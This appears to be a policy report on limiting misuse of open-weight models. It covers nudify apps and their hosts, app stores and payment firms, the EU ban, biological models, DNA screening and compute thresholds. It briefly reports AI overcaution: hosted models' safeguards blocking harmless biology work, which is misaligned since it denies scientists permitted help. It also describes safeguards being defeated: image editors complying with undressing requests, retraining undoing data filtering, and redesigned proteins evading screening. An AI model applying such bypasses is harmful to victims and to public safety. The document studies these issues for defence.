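Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". When researchers find a way past a hosted model's safeguards, the provider can retrain its filter for all users at once, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people can keep the old one and pass it on. Zhuo and colleagues therefore describe the safeguards in open-weight models as static.

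A restriction in the weights has to withstand every attack that people invent after release, along with better tools and cheaper computing power. A worst-case test can't cover all of these. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the best training methods it had in 2025, and people with later methods may get more capability from the same weights.

This makes the time before a developer releases the weights unusually valuable. Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro as hosted models first and planned to publish the weights of each within 11 days. The British and American testers completed a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in that period. AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 8 December, the month after the weights came out.

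## Controls at hosting sites, app stores and payment firms

Once a developer has published a model's weights, other companies have most of the remaining chances to prevent misuse. Most people who want a fake nude of a classmate will use an app or website rather than download the weights and set up software to run them. The owner of that app or website needs servers, visitors and a way to collect money. Controls on the companies that provide these work the same way however little compute the model took to train. The image generator behind the undressing model in the earlier example took 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is half of the EU's lower threshold and 1/2,000 of California's.

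### From a model file to a victim

The undressing model might reach a victim in the following way. A company publishes a general image generator on Hugging Face. Someone fine-tunes it on nude photographs and uploads the adapted version to Civitai, another site for sharing models. Someone else rents cloud servers, puts the model behind a web page, lets visitors sign in with their Google accounts and buys advertisements on Instagram. A teenager clicks on an advertisement, uploads a classmate's photo, pays by card and posts the resulting image in a group chat.

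*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the 11 kinds of technology in this chain. Some links depend on very few companies. The paper cites an audit in which the news outlet Indicator found that, of 85 undressing websites, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery and 53 used Google for sign-in.

| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can stop |
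|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing site | The model's files, description and sample images | Downloads from its own site, but not copies people already hold |
| Company that hosts the app or website | The software and, if it looks, the requests | The service, until the owner finds another host |
| App store | The app's description, and what it does in a test | New installations |
| Search engine or advertising platform | Search terms, advertisements and the pages they lead to | Much of the flow of new visitors |
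| Payment firm | The seller's identity, website and sales | Card payments, but not free use or cryptocurrency |
| Social platform | The finished image and any complaint about it | Further spread on that platform |

A model-sharing site can affect many apps by removing one model, but it has little information about how any user will use that model. Social platforms can see the abusive image itself, but only after someone has made it.

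### Civitai and Hugging Face

In April 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people. It did so under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users who had saved copies uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still there more than a week after 404 Media's report.

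Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) tested how well those rules work on Spaces, the free demonstrations that let anyone run a model in a browser. The study used a language model to read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% had code to check the output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. The few checks mostly relied on a ready-made function that detects explicit images, which a Space's author must choose to add.

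The researchers then gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a person and asked in plain words for a topless version. Seven complied. Finally, they set up their own Spaces, which recorded requests but always returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. About 650 were to undress or sexualise the person in the photo, and about 50 of the sexual requests targeted a child. Only 3.6% of all requests involved recognisable public figures.

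The share across Hugging Face may be lower than 73%, although Bouchaud and Semenzin consider that figure a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces for adult use. People with ordinary photos to edit can use ChatGPT or Gemini, so an unknown free tool may attract an unusually large share of the people those services refuse. The researchers also counted requests, not people, and some users may have reworded a failed request and tried again. The audit is better evidence that demand exists than of how common it is across the site.

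The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee put the findings to Hugging Face in a letter on 30 July (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Defenders of open source reply that a repository is not an undressing service, and that the same logic would make any cloud provider responsible for its customers (The Next Web, *The EU is banning nudify apps*). This defence is stronger for stored files than for Spaces. A file of weights has many uses, and Hugging Face can't see what happens after a download. But it provides the servers for Spaces, so it could put one filter in front of all the image tools instead of leaving each author to decide whether to add one.

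### App stores, search and advertising

Offlimits (2025), a Dutch report on ten undressing websites, found no apps in the Apple and Google stores that were specifically aimed at making nudes. In 2026, however, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women, fully or partly. According to Ding and colleagues, these apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, part of which went to Apple and Google.

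The two counts probably differ because Offlimits looked for apps with that stated purpose, while the later study looked at what apps could do. So many of the 705 million downloads must have been for ordinary photo editing. Apple and Google removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) describe the same weakness in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*. App stores have begun to remove apps marketed for undressing people in photos, but an app sold for harmless face swaps can produce the same images. To catch such an app, a store has to upload a test picture, because the app's description doesn't mention this capability.

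App stores have more influence over companies that rely on them to distribute their apps. In late December 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made thousands of sexualised images of adults and children. X limited the chatbot's image generation to paying subscribers in January, but journalists found that free users could still generate images through Grok's website and app. NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store. Undressing websites don't face that threat because they can operate without an app.

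Such a website still needs visitors. Offlimits found that Google's first results included pages that compared and promoted undressing sites, although Google had promised in 2024 to remove such links or rank them lower. The Fuller Project, a news organisation, reports that the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar found Google lagging behind in this work. Meta blocks searches for "nudify" and has sued one advertiser, but AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* describes the problem as still widespread on Meta. In December 2026, Mantzarlis again found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the largest sites (*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026).

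### Cutting off the money

Civitai's rule change shows that payment firms can force a site to act without a new law. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to refuse to serve sellers of tools for making fake nudes. Indicator has estimated that undressing apps bring in more than $36 million, revenue their owners could lose if payment firms refused them.

Payment controls don't directly stop free use. When Mantzarlis tested ten sites, eight started to undress the picture without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. These free images are presumably meant to attract paying customers. A site owner who can't collect money still has to pay for servers, so a payment ban might eventually end the free samples too. It wouldn't affect a hobbyist who runs the model at home.

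### The EU ban and its first day

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that realistically depict identifiable people's intimate parts, or show those people in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. The ban applies to images, video and audio. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

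- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it.

The second rule matters more for small general-purpose image generators. The regulation's preamble lists cleaned training data, refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. For this one harm, a start-up that offers an image editor now needs measures that other laws require only of much larger developers, if at all.

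The Act usually exempts free and open-source systems, but the exemption doesn't cover banned practices (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Open models may still fall partly outside the ban, because it applies to AI systems, and a bare file of weights may not be one until somebody adds software to run it. The Act's duties on users also don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photo may therefore fall outside the ban, leaving the case to national criminal law.

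Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first morning, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most visited undressing sites from Germany and Italy. The ten had received more than 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. Their main safeguard was a box or pop-up in which users confirmed that they had consent. None of the ten rejected the test picture because of its content. At least two sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen. Alibaba's licences for Qwen contain no behavioural restrictions, so the company probably couldn't claim a breach.

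The test used an AI-generated picture to avoid undressing a real person, so it can't show how a site would treat a real victim's photo. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process images or get legal protection to test the sites with donated photos.

The tenth site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The European Commission sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of these tools. In a press release, the Austrian Greens complained that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but a regulator who can't find a site's owner will have to work through companies such as Cloudflare and Google, though the ban is aimed at those who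 provide or use the undressing system.

MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Italy's data protection authority barred the undressing service Clothoff from processing Italians' personal data.

### Removal laws in the United States and Britain

Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The duty also covers deepfakes and copies of the image, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprint of official advice. If a platform misses the deadline, the victim can report it to the Federal Trade Commission, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

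The Act also bans publishing such images without consent, but its duties for companies don't extend to models, apps or payment firms. Most state laws leave those out too. Ding and colleagues read 63 of them and found only five that explicitly target technology companies. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make the material. Arkansas's lets the attorney general sue a tool's provider if someone used the tool to make the material and the provider lacked reasonable safeguards.

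Britain also requires removal within 48 hours. Digital Watch, a policy news site, reported that Keir Starmer's government wanted one report to be enough to remove an image from all platforms, with later uploads blocked automatically. Platforms can block these uploads by hash-matching, which compares a short fingerprint of the reported image with that of each new upload. This catches copies but not a new fake made from the same photo. Ministers also planned guidance that would require internet providers to block uncooperative sites. The Next Web reported that a ban on undressing tools was due by the end of 2026.

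EU law has no fixed deadline for removal. In *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes, though only eight had manipulated images online at the time. For 26 members, the search index still held records from sites that had gone offline. The researchers want search engines to drop all results for a site once the authorities seize it, and they want app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to be required to check their customers.

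### Watermarks and provenance labels

A provenance label is information attached to a file identifying the tool that made or changed it. A watermark is a pattern in the image itself, usually invisible, that a detector can recognise. A screenshot loses the label but may keep the watermark, though heavy editing can damage the watermark.

The EU has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People who publish deepfakes must also label them. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026). The rules also cover open-source systems.

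A mark showing that AI made or altered a picture is less useful for fake nudes than for faked news photos, because it doesn't show a platform whether the person pictured consented. American platforms don't need to know whether the picture is fake, since the Take It Down Act covers both real and artificial images. The mark may help the victim more, who can use it to prove to a school or an employer that the image is false, though this won't undo the humiliation.

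With an open-weight model, software often adds the watermark in a separate step after the model has made the image. Anyone running the model can delete that step, just as someone building a Space can leave out the check for explicit content. A developer can instead train the model to watermark everything it makes, but further training may undo this.

A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that an image is real. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 intimate images, of which 500 are AI-generated, and 200 of those 500 carry a mark. Then 300 of the 800 unmarked images are AI-generated, so the absence of a mark lowers the chance that an image is AI-generated only from 50% to 37.5%.

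### Export controls and free speech

A government could try to act earlier by restricting who may receive the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once weights are public, and that export controls then work only at certain points in the chain. A hosted model is much easier to control, as the June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers.

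A licence rule could only delay the first release of an open-weight image generator or restrict what an American company hosts. American export rules also provide little control over a model like Qwen, which a Chinese company publishes.

Requiring a licence to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to weights, since nobody writes or reads them as programmers do code. A developer could argue that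 publishing weights still communicates research.

Laws against undressing tools, which concern images rather than model weights, face a separate legal challenge. Minnesota's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, forbids website and app owners to let users undress people in pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts speech because of its content and is too broad. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the trial court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. An appeals court temporarily blocked the law on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

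Masnick (2026), a technology commentator, condemns both Grok's conduct and undressing apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". The EU's drafters tried to limit such objections by making their ban cover only realistic depictions of identifiable people, exempting images made with consent, and requiring only reasonable safeguards from providers whose tools have another purpose.

### Whether takedowns reduce the harm

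Critics argue that takedowns only move the trade elsewhere, and the record partly supports them. In February 2018 Reddit banned a forum where more than 90,000 subscribers exchanged face-swapped pornography. Many members moved to MrDeepFakes, which grew to over 650,000 users. Moving has also become easier. Early face-swap tools required expertise, while *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of undressing communities on the forum 4chan, describes the skill now needed as remarkably low.

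MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, after a service provider it relied on cut it off and the site lost data. It stayed closed, perhaps because the owners lacked what they needed to restart it. Its users may well have gone elsewhere, but they lost a market for commissions and a forum where experienced members taught beginners.

The re-uploads from Civitai are limited evidence of displacement, because the figure of 5,000 leaves out models that were not re-uploaded, and a model may have fewer users on its new site. The extent of displacement depends on how much use moves with the models. If a site with 4 million visits a month closes and 70% of those visits go to its rivals, the closure still prevents 1.2 million visits a month. People who act on impulse may give up after a dead link, though determined abusers will keep looking.

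The available traffic figures can't show whether total use of undressing services is falling, because they measure different things. The research firm Graphika counted over 24 million unique visitors to 34 services in September 2023. Mantzarlis's figure of 38 million for October 2026 is for visits to ten sites, and one person can make many visits. Ding and colleagues list the ripple effects of such interventions as a subject for future research.

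Researchers could use the EU ban to measure them. If visits from the EU fall over the coming months while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban is probably having an effect, though some users will hide their location. Researchers would also have to track new sites, not just the ten that were popular in October. Even if all visits from the EU stopped, more than 80% of those sites' October traffic would remain.

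## Safeguards for biological models and DNA orders

Unlike undressing apps, which have hardly any legitimate use, biological models are ordinary research tools. They are trained mainly on DNA, RNA or protein data, and scientists use them to predict or design biological sequences.

Many biological models learn in much the same way as language models. DNA is a string made from four chemical letters, and a protein is a string made from 20 kinds of amino acid. During training, the model receives natural sequences with some letters hidden and predicts the missing ones. Natural selection has removed most sequences that don't work, so a model that predicts well has learned something about which sequences work. Scientists can then use it to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein, or to propose new sequences.

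Biological AI models can already design whole viruses. Bengio and colleagues describe a model that generated a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first example of genome-scale AI design. The virus infects bacteria, not people.

### Evo 2 and ESM3 beside the thresholds

Two of the largest biological models are Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, and ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Its dataset contains 8.8 trillion tokens, according to *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025). One training pass through that data would take about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 40 billion parameters × 8.8 trillion tokens). EvolutionaryScale reported using about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train the largest version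 of ESM3.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Below the EU's 10^25 line | Below the 10^26 line in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.1 × 10^24 | About 5 times | About 50 times |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.1 × 10^24 | About 9 times | About 90 times |
| A protein model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 315 billion tokens | 5.7 × 10^21 | About 1,800 times | About 18,000 times |

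Evo 2 and ESM3 exceed the threshold of 10^23 operations that President Biden's revoked order set for models of biological sequences. Most biological models are much smaller, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters. A protein model uses all its compute to learn about proteins, while a general-purpose model also has to learn subjects such as law, cookery and programming. Epoch AI thinks that progress in this field depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for misuse.

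A lower threshold for biology would also be hard to apply in practice, because developers often don't publish enough to work out a model's compute. Epoch AI had compute estimates for only 163 of the 361 models in an earlier dataset. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls it an open question how well compute tracks the capability and risk of biological tools. It adds that many research groups in different countries build these tools, which makes both self-regulation and enforcement harder than for language models.

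### How many have safeguards

Few developers of biological models report any safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models, though the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

Epoch AI's 2026 update covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Its researchers found about 34,000 candidate papers in scientific databases, used language models to pick out the relevant ones and extract the details, and then checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. Overall, 3.2% of the models had any safeguard, but that includes leading general-purpose language models, nearly all of which have safeguards. Among the rest, the share was 1.4%.

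The published percentages fit a group of about 17 models. Roughly 11 of them used safety techniques after the main training, six left dangerous sequences out of the training data, and one filtered requests or answers. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment.

The survey could miss safeguards that a paper doesn't mention, and it provides little information about models that drug companies keep private. A missing safeguard also isn't always a problem, since a model of plant enzymes may not need one. Knowing how developers release the riskiest tools is more useful.

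For their 2025 Global Risk Index, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogens' properties, and narrowed these to 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They then scored each tool on its abilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability.

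In RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, specialists rated 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they needed a closer look. They saw no need for immediate action on the other 29. Bengio and colleagues report that 61.5% of the red tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. Availability counts towards the score, so open tools are more likely to be rated red, but anyone can still download these eight.

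RAND is building an observatory to keep the index up to date. The public will see summaries, while trusted governments will get the detailed assessments. Developers will also get a calculator that estimates a tool's risk from its features and how they plan to release it.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Evo 2's developers published its weights, but they trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale removed many viral proteins from the training data for the open version of ESM3. Developers of language models filter training data in the same way, but filtering is easier for biological models because public databases already label sequences by species.

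Evo 2 initially did poorly on the viruses missing from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether retraining would close this gap. Retraining on some viruses quickly and cheaply restored the model's performance on their close relatives. It helped much less with more distant groups, and in one case hardly at all. The researchers also found that Evo 2 contained some information relevant to the missing viruses before any retraining.

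Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also recovered part of the ability that filtering had withheld from Evo 2. But they couldn't tell how much the filtering had removed, because nobody has an unfiltered version of the model for comparison.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own protein models with and without viral data. The team, which includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out viral data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins.

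Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. Between the smallest and largest size, unfiltered models got much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Filtered models made only 36% of that improvement, but 99% of the unfiltered models' improvement on other proteins. The 36% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%.

Retraining undid nearly all of this for less than $80, even in the largest model. It took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than half a percent of the compute needed to train that model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. At present it is about as low as the cost of retraining the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance*. The data needed for retraining is also easier to find, because most of the relevant protein data is public.

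These tests measure how well a model handles viral proteins. No benchmark yet connects such scores to a person's ability to cause harm, so it is unclear whether the retrained models are dangerous. The researchers kept the models' weights, filtered data and retraining code private anyway.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that data filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them. Some of that delay comes from the time and skill that retraining requires, and general-purpose AI agents may reduce both. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may help people choose and run a suitable biological tool and get around its safeguards. Safeguards that depend on users lacking skill are therefore likely to weaken even if the biological model doesn't change.

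### Managed access for scientists

A developer can instead keep the weights private and let scientists use the model through its servers. Google DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins, to selected researchers. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes a framework for managed access with three parts: risk levels for tools, tiers of access, and ways to verify that a user is legitimate.

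The approach suits companies better than the universities that make most biological models. A company with paying customers already has customer accounts and support staff, but a university group may publish a model and move on to its next grant, leaving nobody to run servers or read applications. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's database are available solely through a programming interface, the kind of access that a developer can most easily control.

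Restrictions also affect research built on other people's models. About a fifth of the models in the database are fine-tuned versions of an existing one, and 58 of them build on the protein model family ESM-2. If ESM-2's developer had withheld the weights, those teams would have needed permission or a different model. Scientists who use hosted general-purpose models also complain that safeguards often block harmless biology work, according to interviews reported in NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026).

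### Restricting the most dangerous data

Maiwald and colleagues' retraining was cheap partly because they could get the data. They also found that a model generally needed data from a particular virus family to perform well on that family, and that data from other families didn't easily make up for its absence. Both results suggest that controlling access to the data could work better than removing it from one developer's training set.

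*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, with higher levels for types of data likely to add more to a model's dangerous abilities. The proposed controls apply to newly created data, since nobody can recall sequences that laboratories around the world have already copied. They would therefore do little to limit what today's models can learn, but could limit what future models learn from new experiments.

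Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that scientists shouldn't post it where "no one can track who downloads it". Pannu also said that no expert-backed guidance yet explains which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers have to guess what to leave out.

Many scientists object that biology progresses through open data. Guerra, who works on biosecurity at RAND, acknowledges this in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), saying that biology exists "for discovery and saving lives". Guerra proposes funding large new data collections to help cure diseases, and restricting only the datasets most relevant to misuse, which legitimate scientists could still use.

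The objection is harder to answer in emergencies. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia scientist who admires the proposal, asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine developers began working from it within days. An emergency exception could prevent most of the delay, but an official would have to grant it while knowing very little about the outbreak.

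The strength of these objections depends on how much data the controls would cover. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' mid-sized models, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans took out 0.11% of the training sequences. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8%, but the resulting increase in the model's errors on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large as with the narrower removal. Narrow controls might provide much of the protection of broad ones while leaving most of virology open. But the scientists most affected would include those who study human disease.

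### A DNA order from request to refusal

A person with a dangerous design on a computer still has to physically make it. Bengio and colleagues think synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward way to make a modified pathogen, because it doesn't require an infectious sample. Companies that make DNA to order can therefore stop some attempts, whichever model produced the design.

A DNA synthesis company that screens its orders first checks who the customer is, whether the customer's institution exists and whether the delivery address belongs to it. Software then compares the submitted sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, looking for related sequences as well as exact copies. Most orders match nothing worrying, and the company makes the DNA.

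If the sequence or the customer raises concern, a specialist reviews the order. A match to a dangerous microbe may not indicate a threat, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless ones. If the gene is a concern, the specialist asks what the customer wants it for and whether the institution has approved the work. A vaccine laboratory can usually answer these questions and get its DNA. The company should refuse a buyer who can't answer them, and may report the attempt to the authorities.

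Sequence comparison and customer checks can each flag orders that the other might miss, such as an unexpected sequence ordered by a customer with good credentials, or a harmless-looking sequence ordered by a customer who raises doubts.

### Proteins that the software didn't recognise

Sequence comparison detects dangerous proteins by their resemblance to known ones. AI design tools make this less reliable because they can change much of a protein's sequence in ways intended to preserve its shape and function. In a study published in 2025, Microsoft researchers used such tools to redesign known proteins of concern and ran the results through the screening software that DNA companies use.

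EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary account, reports that over 75% of the redesigned proteins evaded screening before the software's makers issued a fix, and that detection was about 97% afterwards. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first seems to describe the weakest screening program, while the second is an average across programs and covers only the designs most likely to keep their original function.

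The researchers did all this on computers and made none of the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful. More reassuringly, it showed that the makers of screening software could improve it within months and distribute the fix to their customers.

The remaining 3% still matters because software can produce designs far faster than people can test them. But a customer can't place thousands of orders without attracting attention, and each flagged order gives the company a reason to check that customer's other orders. The next fix will also have to handle better design tools, and sequences that resemble nothing in the database will be even harder to judge.

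### Rules on screening

At the end of 2025, no general law in the United States, Britain or the European Union required every DNA company to screen its orders.

Under a framework the White House issued in 2024, scientists with federal research funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders and customers. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for such a condition on federal funding, and also for a way for DNA companies to share information about suspicious customers. A funding condition covers most American universities but not buyers who use private money.

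Britain published voluntary screening guidance for DNA companies and their buyers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose binding duties on companies that sell DNA sequences of concern. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve the proposal before it could become law.

A voluntary system puts careful companies at a disadvantage because they pay for software and specialists and lose some orders to competitors that ask fewer questions. A legal duty would remove that disadvantage within one country, though buyers might still order from abroad.

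### What 153 novices achieved

All these safeguards take money and time, so it matters how much AI helps a would-be attacker. The best public evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety filters, so refusals by a filter can't explain the results.

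Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on harmless tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main test was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
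| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group with language models got further on average, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

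Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how healthy cells look or how to hold a pipette. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them grew more convinced that the models would have helped. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and novices were unlikely to notice these errors.

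Other evidence suggests greater risk. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology protocols, and another in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Such tests can miss practical difficulties that Hong and colleagues' participants faced every day, but an expert may be able to use advice that a novice can't.

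The trial was also too small to rule out a considerable effect. Its design assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a very large benefit on average, but it is much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

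The study provides even less evidence about late 2026, because language models have improved greatly and agents can now run specialised software for their users. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded a picture to one. People who use these tools every day might have benefited more from them.

The trial didn't test trained biologists, who may gain more from AI than novices do. It also didn't measure what a biological model such as Evo 2 adds, because it compared access to general language models with ordinary internet access. The researchers provided the laboratory and the DNA, so participants didn't have to set up a workplace, obtain restricted materials or get an order past a screening company.

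## Whether these safeguards complement or replace compute monitoring

A DNA company can refuse a dangerous order, and an app store can remove an undressing app, without knowing how much compute went into the model behind it. Governments may therefore wonder whether they still need compute monitoring, meaning oversight based on measuring, reporting or restricting the computing power used to train or run models. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers support compute thresholds if governments design them well, some reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and some would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. Other writers doubt that any attempt to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation can last, and would focus on defence instead.

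### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend thresholds with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Some general-purpose models will gain abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and regulators need to find those models early.
2. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, so the largest training runs are the likeliest place for such abilities to appear.
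3. A developer can know its compute early and cheaply, while test results and user numbers come later and are harder to obtain.
4. A threshold should therefore select models for notification and testing, and the test results should decide which safeguards a model needs.

Heim and Koessler would let a regulator impose precautions based on compute alone, but only if it can drop them once they prove unnecessary. Critics tend to overlook that condition. Heim and Koessler also think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all. Transformer proposes the same two-stage system but limits it to "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models don't have yet but may soon develop. It concedes that thresholds are poorly suited to nonconsensual sexual imagery.

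A small model that writes good scam letters therefore does not count against this position, because its defenders never claimed that compute monitoring would catch such a model. But this leaves most misuse of below-threshold models to other tools.

The second premise is the most open to challenge. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe pre-training and later phases usually add only about 1%. Yet they report that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, while its official total barely changed. Transformer suggests also covering models that perform about as well as those above the threshold, but calls this "a bit of a fudge". Someone would have to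 test a model to find out whether this rule covered it.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold do not become dangerous. The second condition has already failed for fraud and sexual imagery. The first could fail if developers learn to spread a training run over many small, unmonitored clusters. Transformer considers secret frontier training very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government about it. That argument is persuasive for companies, but less so for a hostile state. The remedies in *The Closing Window* include capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Lowering the permitted size would make monitoring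 harder and more intrusive.

### Compute as a poor guide to risk

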